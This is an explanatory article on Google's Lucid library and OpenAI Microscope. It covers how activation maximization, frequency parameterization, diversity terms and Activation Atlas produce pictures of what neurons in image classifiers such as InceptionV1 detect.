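# Lucid and OpenAI Microscope: software for seeing what vision networks detect

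## From DeepDream to Lucid: generating images that activate a neuron

Lucid is an open-source software library for studying neural networks that process images. A user picks part of a trained network, and the library produces a picture to which that part responds strongly. Researchers at Google built Lucid on TensorFlow, the company's machine-learning framework, and released it in March 2018. OpenAI Microscope, a website that opened in April 2020, shows pictures made with Lucid for every significant layer and neuron of several well-known vision networks. OpenAI names Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter as the site's main contributors, and says that it helps to maintain Lucid. Lucid was already two years old when the site opened, but some coverage of the launch, such as KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020), gave the impression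 that it was new and OpenAI's own.

### The parts of an image classifier

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list. Most work with Lucid concerns one classifier, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it with a record result in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. InceptionV1 takes in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and passes it through 22 layers of calculation to produce 1,000 probabilities. Training on labelled photographs tunes the nearly seven million adjustable numbers, called weights, that these calculations use. Programmers don't specify what an ear or a wheel looks like, so researchers have to study the trained network to learn what it detects.

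Most of the layers are convolutional. In the first one, a 7 × 7 grid of weights slides over the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the grid by the weights, adds up the products and sets a negative total to zero. The weights are the same at every position, so a grid that detects a vertical edge in one corner can detect one anywhere in the picture. A channel is one such detector applied at every position. A neuron, or unit, is a channel read at a single position, and its activation is its value for a given picture. Layer mixed4c, or 4c for short, is a little past the middle of InceptionV1 and has 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid of positions, which makes 100,352 neurons. Papers often call a whole channel a neuron, as with "4c:447", OpenAI's notation for channel 447 of layer 4c.

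According to the usual account, a vision network's early layers respond to edges and corners, later ones combine these into parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few respond to whole buildings or trees. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google blog post that started the DeepDream craze, described the layers this way. Checking this account for a particular channel requires a way to turn a number deep in the network into an image.

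### Activation maximization

The method behind both tools is older than InceptionV1. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named it activation maximization. Training changes the weights and leaves the pictures alone; activation maximization does the reverse. One first chooses a target, for instance the average activation of channel 447 in layer 4c, and writes it a(x), where x stands for all the pixel values of the picture. The weights stay frozen. The picture starts as random noise. The network processes it, and the same procedure that serves in training, backpropagation, yields the gradient: for each pixel value, how much a(x) would rise if that value went up slightly. Then every pixel value moves a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

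x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here ε is the step size, chosen by trial and error. The loop repeats until the activation stops growing or a set number of steps has passed. The core of the method has hardly changed since the 2009 report, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states it in nearly the same words.

Climbing in this way finds a local peak, so a different starting picture might lead to a different one. Erhan and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. After each step they rescaled the picture to the average magnitude of the training examples, so that the activation could not grow just because the pixel values did. They ran the climb from nine random starts per unit, and to their surprise most starts ended at roughly the same pattern. They also fed each finished pattern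 back into the network and recorded how the other units responded. Most patterns mainly activated the unit they were made for.

In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out that in large classifiers, a picture optimized for the class "hartebeest" will probably also excite "impala", perhaps more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Such a picture shows something that activates the target neuron, but not necessarily what distinguishes its class from similar ones. One remedy is to maximize the target neuron's share of the total activation in its layer.

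### Why photographs are not enough

An easier way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most, often the top nine. These are called the neuron's dataset examples, and they can be ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, one cannot tell whether the neuron responds to the bird or to the branch. The collection may also lack the image that would settle the question.

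An optimized picture starts from noise, and structure appears in it only because it raised the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) therefore argue in *Feature Visualization*, the article from which Lucid grew, that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. The best-known example comes from *Inceptionism*, which shows pictures generated for the class "dumbbell" in which the dumbbells have muscular arms attached. Because the arms emerged from noise, they are evidence that the network used arms to recognize dumbbells. Photographs of weightlifters could not have shown this, since they would look the same whether or not the network used the arms.

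An optimized image may leave out other things that excite the same neuron. Photographs from the dataset are better at revealing these because they show a range of inputs at a range of activations. For example, channel 143 of layer mixed4a responds mostly to fur, but its optimized image has eyes and downward-curving edges, so someone who saw only that image would call the channel a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes. The dataset photographs also included a spoon with the texture and colour of fur. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the two kinds of evidence as complements. The optimized image shows what causes the neuron to fire, while the photographs show how it behaves in practice and whether it has a second, unrelated trigger.

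### Why the plain method produces noise

On a modern classifier, the loop described above does not give a recognizable picture. Nguyen and colleagues show the result for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of an influential 2012 classifier. The image scores as a bell pepper but looks like coloured static. It consists of high frequencies, meaning values that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Adversarial examples are closely related, but their optimization starts from a real photograph, and changes too small to notice are enough to make the network classify a school bus as an "ostrich". In both cases, the optimization finds inputs that activate the network but that no camera would produce.

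Part of the noise comes from the gradient itself. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace it to strides. Many convolutional layers shrink the picture by moving their grid of weights two pixels at a time. Backpropagation sends each output's gradient back to all the pixels the grid covered at that position. If the grid's width is not a multiple of the stride, the grid covers some pixels at more positions than their neighbours. With a grid three pixels wide and a stride of two, every other pixel receives twice as many contributions; in two dimensions the factor becomes four. InceptionV1's first layer has this defect. Its 7 × 7 grid moves two pixels at a time, so it covers each pixel away from the border at 9, 12 or 16 positions, depending only on the pixel's location. The gradient therefore contains a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the picture,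 and each step of gradient ascent strengthens it.

Max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small window, makes the noise worse because the gradient flows back only to that value. Odena and colleagues believe this causes a second, less regular kind of noise. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete, but it is consistent with the good results Erhan and colleagues got in 2009, since their networks were densely connected, without strides or pooling.

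### Three families of remedy

Everyone who has obtained readable pictures has done so by restricting the search. *Feature Visualization* sorts the restrictions into three families.

Frequency penalization targets the noise directly by subtracting a penalty R(x) from the objective, so that the optimization maximizes a(x) − R(x). A common choice for R is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Blurring the picture slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, which are high frequencies too. A bilateral filter, a kind of blur that preserves edges, helps somewhat.

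With transformation robustness, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture by a small random amount before each step. A pattern that excites the neuron only at an exact position on the pixel grid no longer does so after a shift of a few pixels, while a wheel still does. The shifts also move the checkerboard around, so it partly cancels out over many steps. Very small movements are enough, and the procedure uses no built-in information about what the world looks like.

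Learned priors constrain the image most strongly. This method adjusts the input of a second network, a generator, rather than the pixels themselves. The generator has learned to turn a short code into a realistic image. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version in which the code has 4,096 numbers. The gradient runs back through the classifier and then the generator to the code, so the search can only reach images that the generator can produce. The results look almost like photographs.

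That realism makes it harder to tell what the network itself has learned. With the simpler remedies, the picture for "bell pepper" tends to show scattered pieces of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network never learned the shape of a pepper and relies on the skin, or whether it did learn the shape but an optimizer working pixel by pixel finds it easier to add more skin than to assemble one pepper. A generator would draw a whole pepper, but this wouldn't settle the question, because the shape might have come from the generator. The same doubt would apply to the dumbbells if a generator had drawn them, since one trained on photographs of weightlifters could have supplied the arms. Those pictures were constrained only to share simple statistics with natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels, and such a constraint cannot supply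 an arm.

Nguyen and colleagues are less worried about this and hope that a general enough generator will faithfully show whatever the classifier has learned. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all the methods on a scale from unrestricted optimization, which yields noise, to the dataset examples themselves, which contain misleading correlations. A strong learned prior is close to the dataset end. Weaker restrictions seem safer for a tool meant to show what a network detects, even if they produce stranger pictures. The images in *Feature Visualization* rely on random transformations and on representing the image as frequencies instead of pixels.

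### DeepDream, Distill and the release of Lucid

Google's part in this work began with *Inceptionism* in June 2015, by software engineers Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka and intern Christopher Olah. They generated images of single classes from noise. They also took an ordinary photograph, chose a layer and amplified whatever was already active in it: "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" The objective is the sum of the layer's squared activations. Squaring gives the strongest activations the largest gradients, so a cloud that weakly activates a bird detector turns into a bird over repeated steps. Two weeks later the three published the code as *DeepDream* (2015), and many artists began using it.

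DeepDream was an imprecise research tool because it mixed all the channels of a layer into one picture. Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, which the GitHub user izgzhen copied in 2018, went back to single channels of GoogLeNet. Its naive version starts with a grey image with a little noise and takes 20 steps of gradient ascent to increase the activation of one channel in a layer inside mixed4d. The next version enlarges the image twice during the process, by a factor of 1.4 each time, so that coarse shapes form before detail, but high frequencies still dominate. The notebook's main trick is to split the gradient into frequency bands and scale each to the same strength, which lets broad shapes grow as fast as fine texture. Ten steps at each of three sizes then produce a smooth image in a few seconds on a graphics processor.

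*Feature Visualization* followed in November 2017, in the online journal *Distill*. Carter and Olah had launched the journal eight months earlier, with OpenAI, DeepMind and others, to publish interactive articles that explain machine learning (Carter and Olah, 2017). Its volunteer editors stopped publishing it in July 2021, citing burnout and announcing a year's hiatus "which may be extended indefinitely" (Distill, 2021).

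According to the statement of contributions in *Feature Visualization*, all the experiments ran on code that Mordvintsev had written, some of it already public, which he, Olah and Schubert refined into Lucid. Mordvintsev had discovered how much it helps to even out the frequencies of the gradient. Olah recast this as a form of gradient ascent in a different coordinate system, with adaptive step sizes, and the two worked out the consequences together. The article calls this probably its largest technical contribution. Olah drafted most of the text, and Schubert made the appendix, which has a picture for every InceptionV1 channel from layer 3a to layer 5b. The pictures show local textures in 3a, billiard balls and trees in 4b, and wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes in 4c. In 5b, the last of these layers, most of the pictures are collages that make little sense.

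Lucid's code repository dates from 25 January 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the library on 6 March in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, alongside a Distill article of the same title and notebooks that could be run in a browser without installing anything. They presented it as "building off our work on DeepDream", and Lucid's tutorial calls the library "a kind of spiritual successor" to DeepDream, with more flexible parts meant for research.

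## How the Lucid library works, and why it was archived

After installing Lucid, a user can visualize a channel with three lines of Python. Two load a network, and the third is render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476"), the first example in Lucid's tutorial. The call runs 512 steps of gradient ascent and produces a 128 × 128 pixel picture for channel 476 of layer mixed4a. It also prints a final score (1,151 in the tutorial). The suffix "pre_relu" selects the channel's values before the network sets negative ones to zero. These values still vary with small changes in the picture when the neuron's output is stuck at zero, so the optimizer has a gradient it can use.

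### What happens in one call

The library has five main modules, and a user can change what one of them does without touching the others.

| Module | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| modelzoo | the name of a bundled network, or a saved file | a network with fixed weights and named layers |
| optvis.param | the picture's size and the way to represent it | a picture computed from adjustable numbers |
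| optvis.transform | a range, such as a shift of up to 8 pixels | a function that alters a picture at random within that range |
| optvis.objectives | a layer, and usually a channel or position in it | a function that turns the network's activations into one score |
| optvis.render | all of the above, an optimizer and a number of steps | the finished picture, and earlier stages on request |

At each step, the parameterization computes a picture from the current numbers, and the transforms shift and distort it. The network processes the result, and the objective reduces the activations to a score. TensorFlow then traces the gradient back through this whole chain to the adjustable numbers, and an optimizer called Adam updates them. Apart from a correction in the early steps, Adam's rule is

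z ← z + η · m / (√v + δ)

where z is one of the numbers, η the learning rate, m a running average of its recent gradients, v a running average of their squares, and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division by √v, a number with small but consistent gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

As of version 0.3, Lucid's model zoo offered 27 vision networks through the same interface, though layer names still differ between networks. One layer of InceptionV4, a later relative of InceptionV1, is called "InceptionV4/InceptionV4/Mixed_6b/concat". Users can also import their own networks by specifying the size of the input picture, the names of the input and outputs, and the range of pixel values the network expects. Many networks take values from 0 to 1, but InceptionV1 takes values from −117 to 138. According to Lucid's import guide, a wrong range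 is the most common cause of bugs, and a nasty one, because the code runs without an error but draws the wrong picture. Pictures can also look odd because of how a network was trained. Some training procedures randomly rotate the hues of the photographs, for example, which teaches the network to ignore hue.

### Objectives

Let h[i, j, c] be the activation at row i and column j in channel c of a layer. Let ℓₖ be the logit of class k, meaning the raw score that a classifier computes before it converts all the scores into probabilities. The main objectives in *Feature Visualization* are then:

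- neuron: h[i, j, c]
- channel: the average of h[i, j, c] over all positions i, j
- layer, or DeepDream: the average of h[i, j, c]² over all positions and channels
- class logit: ℓₖ
- class probability: pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σₘ exp(ℓₘ)

Most of the article's pictures use the channel objective. This objective averages over every position, so it tends to fill the picture with repetitions of a pattern, while the neuron objective produces the pattern once.

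For whole classes, logits give better pictures than probabilities. The usual explanation follows from the gradient of the log-probability:

∂ log pₖ/∂x = ∂ℓₖ/∂x − Σₘ pₘ · ∂ℓₘ/∂x

The second term rewards any change that lowers the scores of rival classes. This is often easier than drawing the class itself, so the optimizer does it instead. Olah and his co-authors mention another possible explanation, that the conversion into probabilities is hard to optimize through. Work on adversarial examples had solved this problem with an equivalent objective that is easier to optimize, but here it did no better than raw probabilities. It should have helped if the difficulty of optimizing were the main trouble, so the usual explanation looks likelier. Probabilities do become a sensible target when a learned prior restricts the search to realistic pictures.

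Lucid's objectives can be added, subtracted and multiplied by weights. The tutorial adds the objectives for channels 476 and 465 of mixed4a and optimizes the sum. According to the documentation of Lucent, a port of Lucid to PyTorch, the older technique of blurring the picture at each step can also be written as an objective. Subtracting k times this objective has the same effect as mixing 1 − k parts of the picture with k parts of a blurred copy.

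Lucid also has an objective for a weighted sum of all the channels in a layer, which corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. A user can choose the weights at random and look at what appears. Earlier researchers had disagreed on whether such random directions are as meaningful as single channels. In the experience of Olah and his co-authors, random directions often look interpretable, but less often than channels do.

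### The diversity term

To make several pictures of one channel differ, as in the fur example, Lucid first computes a Gram matrix G for each picture, which has one entry for every pair of channels c and d in a layer:

G[c, d] = Σ h[i, j, c] · h[i, j, d], summed over all positions i, j

An entry is large if the two channels are strongly active in the same places. The sum discards where those places are, so two pictures with the same textures in different arrangements have nearly the same matrix. The diversity term then compares the matrices of every pair of pictures a and b, treating each matrix as one long vector:

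D = − Σ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖), summed over all pairs with a ≠ b

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. Lucid maximizes D together with the ordinary objective. The method comes from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another by making their Gram matrices alike, rather than different as Lucid does.

The term produces several kinds of ball for channel 9 of mixed5a, and cats, foxes and cars for channel 55 of mixed4e. Photographs from the dataset confirm that second mixture, although a fox's face and the body of a car have no obvious connection. Researchers later called such neurons polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* takes this mixture as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

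The diversity term pushes the pictures to differ, which can introduce things unrelated to the channel, such as stray eyes. It also doesn't divide a channel's range the way a person would. For example, the ball pictures don't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. An unexpected object in one of these pictures is therefore only weak evidence that the channel detects that object, unless photographs confirm it.

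### Storing the picture as frequencies

By default, Lucid adjusts a picture's Fourier coefficients rather than its pixels. These coefficients give the strength and position of the waves of different frequencies that add up to the picture. The choice of coordinates affects gradient ascent, and a good first guess is a set in which the values for natural images are uncorrelated and vary equally, which takes three steps to reach.

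Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and this correlation is equally strong everywhere in a picture. Switching to Fourier coefficients removes correlations that are the same at every position. The coefficients still differ in size, because in natural images the strength of a wave is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency. Dividing the adjustable numbers by f when converting them into a picture compensates for this, so all frequencies have equal energy in the new coordinates.

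The third step deals with colour. Red, green and blue values rise and fall together, mostly with brightness. If Σ is the 3 × 3 matrix of their covariances, the article uses a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a triangular matrix L such that Σ = L Lᵀ. Multiplying three uncorrelated numbers by L gives red, green and blue values with the natural covariance. The whole route from the adjustable numbers z to the pixels x is

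x = σ( C · F⁻¹[ s(f) · z ] / 4 ), with s(f) = √(wh) / max(f, 1/max(w, h))

w and h are the picture's width and height, F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, C is the colour matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps every value into the range from 0 to 1. The maximum in s(f) prevents division by zero at frequency zero, which represents the picture's average colour.

The formula matches the code that ryanholbrook (2021) adapted from Lucid for TensorFlow 2 in *Optimization Visualization*. *Feature Visualization*, a PyTorch port by the GitHub user elichen, uses the same method and colour matrix but divides by f to the power 1.5, so the exact exponent is apparently not critical.

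The article describes the matrix C as a Cholesky factor, but the code uses a different matrix, as Alexander Chebykin pointed out in a 2020 forum question, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*. Lucid's matrix isn't triangular, so it cannot be a Cholesky factor, and its name in the code refers to singular value decomposition. Chebykin then found that the matrix does reproduce the covariance measured from real images, up to a constant. Either method works, because any C for which C Cᵀ is proportional to Σ removes the correlation. In Lucid's version, the first column changes all three colours almost equally, which changes brightness. The second moves red and blue in opposite directions, and the third moves green in the opposite direction to the other two. The brightness column is about 3.6 times as long as the second and 7.5 times as long as the third, so the same change in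 z alters brightness far more than hue.

### Why the coordinates matter

Leave out the sigmoid and write the rest of the route as x = Tz, where T is a matrix. Let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. The gradient with respect to z is then Tᵀg, and a plain step of size ε in that direction changes the picture by

ε · T Tᵀ g

Ordinary gradient ascent on pixels would change the image by εg. Both steps increase the objective, but they can look very different. In a picture 128 pixels wide, the longest wave has a frequency of 1/128 cycles per pixel and the shortest wave along a row has a frequency of 1/2, so s(f) is 64 times as large for the longest wave. T enters the step twice, so the longest wave is amplified 64², or 4,096, times as much as the shortest. Adam largely cancels one of the two factors of 64, leaving a ratio of about 64. The checkerboard noise that ruins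 the plain method consists of short waves, so it grows slowly.

The new coordinates don't move the peaks, because T has an inverse and so Tᵀg is zero only where g is zero. But a large network has very many local peaks, and the new coordinates can change which one the climb reaches from a given starting point.

*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates regularize the picture, by restricting what it can be, or only speed up the optimization. With the plain method, pictures keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it hasn't settled on a poor local maximum and might eventually reach the same result. But the new coordinates seem to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other remedy. In the tutorial, channel 2 of mixed4a scores 809 after 512 steps on pixels and 1,191 after as many steps with frequencies and uncorrelated colours, which fits either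 explanation. The difference matters little to a user, because nobody runs the optimization to its end and the finished picture shows whatever grows first.

### The settings behind the published pictures

Unless it notes otherwise, the article ran Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, five times as many steps as in the tutorial. Before each step, the program altered the picture in this order:

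1. Pad it by 16 pixels on each side to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

These transforms lower the score. In Lucid's tutorial, the score for channel 476 of mixed4a is 2,420 without transforms, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with a full set that includes scaling between 80 and 119 percent. Most of the lost score came from patterns that work only at exact pixel positions. Scores can therefore be compared only between runs with the same settings, and a higher score does not mean a more informative picture.

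### Two channels at once

A notebook that accompanies the article uses Lucid to show how channels combine. It uses channel 111 of mixed4b, labelled "large fluffy" in a code comment, and channel 476 of mixed4a, labelled "art". An image optimized for the first channel alone scores 791, and an image optimized for the second alone scores 1,147. A single image optimized for their sum scores 1,273.

If one picture could excite both channels as much as their separate pictures do, the joint score would be 1,938. The actual score is about a third lower. Chance explains very little of this gap, since the "art" channel's score here, 1,147, is within half a percent of the tutorial's 1,151. The likelier reason is that the two patterns compete. Each score is an average over all positions, so an area that suits one channel less well lowers that channel's score, and the optimized picture is a compromise.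 Some pairs lose less, such as channels 476 and 465 of mixed4a, which together reach 2,312 in the tutorial, or 79 percent of the sum of their separate scores.

The joint score doesn't show how much each channel contributes. A plain sum favours whichever channel gains more activation from a given change, so the "art" channel may well account for most of the 1,273. To find out, one would have to measure the two activations separately, or give the channels different weights and see how the picture changes.

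The same notebook draws a row of six pictures that change gradually from one channel to another. If the six were optimized separately, their objects would appear in different places. To keep the objects lined up, the notebook builds each picture from a part of its own and a low-resolution part shared with its neighbours.

In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) generalized this trick to any description of a picture that a gradient can pass through. Their examples include pictures with transparent areas, textures on three-dimensional models, and a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because the network computes colours from coordinates, it can draw the finished picture at any size. In Lucent's version, the network has eight layers by default.

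### The end of maintenance

Lucid never supported TensorFlow 2, which came out in 2019. Lucid's code builds a complete graph of calculations before running it in a session, an approach that TensorFlow 2 no longer uses by default. The README includes a warning about the incompatibility and describes Lucid as research code maintained by volunteers who cannot offer much technical support.

For a while, Lucid's browser notebooks could still run in Colab, a Google service, because one command switched Colab back to TensorFlow 1. A later version of Lucid's tutorial includes this command and stops with an error if the TensorFlow version number doesn't start with 1. The notebooks stopped working in August 2022, when Colab dropped TensorFlow 1.

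In January 2023 the GitHub user ercaronte submitted a change to make Lucid run on TensorFlow 2 and in Colab again, but nobody merged it. According to Ecosyste.ms, the last activity in the code was on 6 February 2023, and 85 issues are open. The TensorFlow organization on GitHub, which owns Lucid's repository, archived it on 10 April 2024, so anyone can still read and copy the code but nobody can change it there. The archive notice gives no reason. The repository was probably archived because the library had been incompatible with current TensorFlow for more than four years and no one had time to rewrite it.

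### Ports and reimplementations

Lucent is the closest substitute. It keeps Lucid's modules and function names, includes InceptionV1, and opens with the same example, channel 476 of mixed4a. Its defaults, in the source code quoted in *Note on Feature Visualization*, are a picture of 128 pixels, 512 steps and a learning rate of 0.05. In 2020, Binxu Wang contributed a pretrained generator to use as a learned prior, which Lucid's standard set lacked. Lucent's *Notebook Library* offers Lim Swee Kiat's adaptations of many Lucid notebooks, for a separate version of the package. They cover diversity, neuron interaction and style transfer, but not three-dimensional textures. According to its README, Lucent is "pre-alpha" and not affiliated with Lucid or OpenAI.

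Luna stayed with TensorFlow. Its developers took inspiration from Lucid but wrote Luna for TensorFlow 2 from the start, so it works with newer models, and old Lucid notebooks need rewriting to use Luna. Like Lucid, it is research code that its developers don't consider ready for production.

Xplique, a broader toolkit for explaining networks built with TensorFlow and its companion Keras, offers these pictures as one method among several. Its *Feature Visualization* documentation shows that it kept Lucid's way of adding and subtracting objectives. One example adds a layer objective with a weight of 3 and subtracts a channel objective with a weight of 5. Xplique also includes MACO, a newer way of generating the pictures.

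It is unclear how actively anyone maintains these packages in 2026. Luna's README includes the phrase "under active development", but with no date. Lucent is probably the best choice for reproducing a picture from the *Distill* articles because it uses the same calls and network as Lucid, though its scores may not match Lucid's exactly.

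## What was built with Lucid: Building Blocks, Activation Atlas and OpenAI Microscope

A picture of one channel shows what that channel detects, but not whether the network relied on it to classify a particular photograph. To address this, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article published alongside Lucid, combines Lucid's pictures with the activations for one photograph and with attribution, an estimate of how much each activation raised the score of a class.

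### Labrador retriever or tiger cat?

The article's main example is a photograph of a puppy next to a kitten. At each position of layer mixed4d, InceptionV1 computes an activation vector with one number per channel. Even experts would learn only that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" from the raw numbers, as Olah and Satyanarayan put it. The article therefore sorts the channels at a position by activation and shows Lucid's picture of each in place of its number. A user who points at the puppy might see pictures of floppy ears, snouts and fur. Word labels would lose detail, because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in how long or droopy an ear they respond most strongly to.

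Lucid can also draw a single picture for a whole activation vector. The objective is Lucid's weighted sum of channels, with the vector v from the photograph supplying the weights. If h is the vector that the generated picture produces, this is the dot product

h · v = Σ h[c] · v[c], summed over all channels c

Placing one such picture at each position gives a grid that looks like the photograph redrawn from the things the layer detects. The article scales each cell by the length of its activation vector so that weak responses don't look as definite as strong ones.

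To connect these detections to the network's answer, the article calculates the attribution of each activation to the logit ℓₖ of class k:

attribution = h[i, j, c] · ∂ℓₖ/∂h[i, j, c]

If a channel has an activation of 3 at some position, and the logit for "Labrador retriever" rises at a rate of 0.2 per unit of that activation, the attribution is 0.6. Adding up the attributions of all channels at one position shows how much that part of the photograph mattered, and adding up one channel's attributions over all positions shows how much that detector mattered. Olah and Satyanarayan had to correct the gradient before making the maps of positions, because max pooling and strides add the same noise to it that spoils naive feature visualization. They divided the gradient of each pooling window among all its inputs in proportion to their activations, then cancelled the checkerboard pattern.

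The display compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat". It shows a picture of each mixed4d channel with large attributions to these classes, along with the net evidence that channel supplies. Hovering over a picture shows a heatmap of where in the photograph the channel was active. A user can see that the network detected a floppy ear and that this raised the score for "Labrador retriever". An ordinary saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most, could mark the ear but not show whether its shape, fur or colour had counted.

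Attribution is the weaker part of this explanation because the formula treats the logit as a linear function of the activations. The later layers are not linear, and two channels may matter only in combination. Olah and Satyanarayan acknowledge that research had found many attribution methods unreliable. They trust attribution between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear, and report that attribution from high-level layers to the output is much more consistent than attribution to pixels. Layer mixed4d is several layers from the output, so the floppy-ear channel's contribution is an estimate. One could check it directly by setting that channel to zero, running the rest of the network and measuring how far the Labrador score falls.

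There is also simply too much to look at, since a single layer can have over 100,000 activations for each photograph. The article reduces them with non-negative matrix factorization. For layer 4c, this means writing the activations as a matrix A with 196 rows, one per position, and 512 columns, one per channel, and then finding two much smaller matrices without negative entries such that

A ≈ W H

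Each row of H is a group of channels that tend to be active together, and the matching column of W shows where in the photograph the group is active. A few groups can then represent the whole layer. However, the groups fit only the photograph they came from.

### An atlas of a million activations

Activation Atlas, which researchers at Google and OpenAI released in March 2019, extends the method from one photograph to a million. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compare channels to letters of the alphabet: a list of 26 letters says less about English than a list of common words does. The atlas shows combinations of channels that often occur together. Making one for a layer takes five steps:

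1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through InceptionV1.
2. From each image, keep the activation vector at one random position away from the edges.
3. Lay out the million vectors on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
4. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
5. Generate one picture for each average, and label it with the class to which the cell's vectors contribute most.

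The plain dot product worked less well here. It can grow because h gets longer, even if h points in a different direction from v. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply it by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

If v has length 1, its dot product is 1 both with an h of length 1 in the same direction and with an h of length 2 at 60 degrees to it. With n = 2, the first h still scores 1 but the second scores 0.25, so the objective favors matching v's direction more strongly.

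In the atlas of layer mixed4c, animal heads lie in the top left. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear below them, followed by feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground that turns into beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have separate regions. The people have rather uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect comes from the training photographs. Comparing layers shows that concepts merge. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, but a single picture in mixed5b combines them and contributes strongly to the class "sandbar".

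The layout can be misleading because UMAP reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so a smooth path across the map, such as from one person to a crowd, may not be smooth in the network. The chosen size of the grid cells also matters, because averaging over a large cell can hide an important feature.

### A baseball in the shark's mouth

Carter and colleagues also made atlases for pairs of similar classes, with the activations arranged by which of the two classes they contribute to more. On the "great white shark" side of a comparison with "grey whale", one picture resembled both a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. The activation behind it contributed most to the class "baseball". So they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark", while a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

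A comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver" similarly suggested that the network recognizes air tanks with features it also uses for steam locomotives. The atlas associated noodles more with woks than with frying pans, but they had less effect on a photograph of a frying pan, as expected from their position near the middle of the map.

The group then tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the class it was meant to disguise. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two images out of five. The rate rose to about one in two when the group tried each patch in all four corners and at different sizes, and counted the best result for each image. They also tested patches of random noise to check that the real patches did more than cover up the original animal.

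These tests are better evidence than the pictures alone, because someone predicted a mistake from a picture and then caused it. But people picked the ten patches from comparisons that looked promising, and other comparisons yielded nothing useful, so the rates don't show how often a picture in an atlas leads to a correct prediction. Patches that a computer optimizes to fool a network work far more reliably, but they don't come from a person's understanding of what the network has confused.

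An atlas can show only activations that the sampled images produce. If no photograph in the sample contains a certain object, the atlas has no picture for it, even if the network would respond to it distinctively. More images of the same kind don't solve this. For the ImageNet atlases, 100,000 activations were often enough. Two atlases are also hard to compare, because similar features appear in different places on each.

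### How OpenAI Microscope worked

Activation Atlas gives an overview of a layer, while OpenAI Microscope was closer to a reference work in which a researcher could look up a particular channel. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* quotes the site's explanation that a "location" is where the user points the microscope and a "technique" is the lens.

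The locations form a hierarchy. A user first chose a model, which appeared as a graph of connected nodes, one for each significant layer. Each node contained hundreds of units, the channels that OpenAI's notation numbers. Some techniques work only at one level. Feature visualization, for example, applied to a unit but not to the node that contained it. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) lists what the site offered:

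- feature visualizations
- DeepDream images
- dataset examples, cut down to the piece of each image that activated the unit most
- synthetic tuning curves, which plot a unit's response to a series of artificial test patterns

Tuning curves come from neuroscience. To test a supposed curve detector, a researcher can draw curves at many angles and plot the unit's response to each. If the unit detects curves in one orientation, the plot peaks there and falls off on both sides. Photographs show this less clearly because many things change at once from one to the next.

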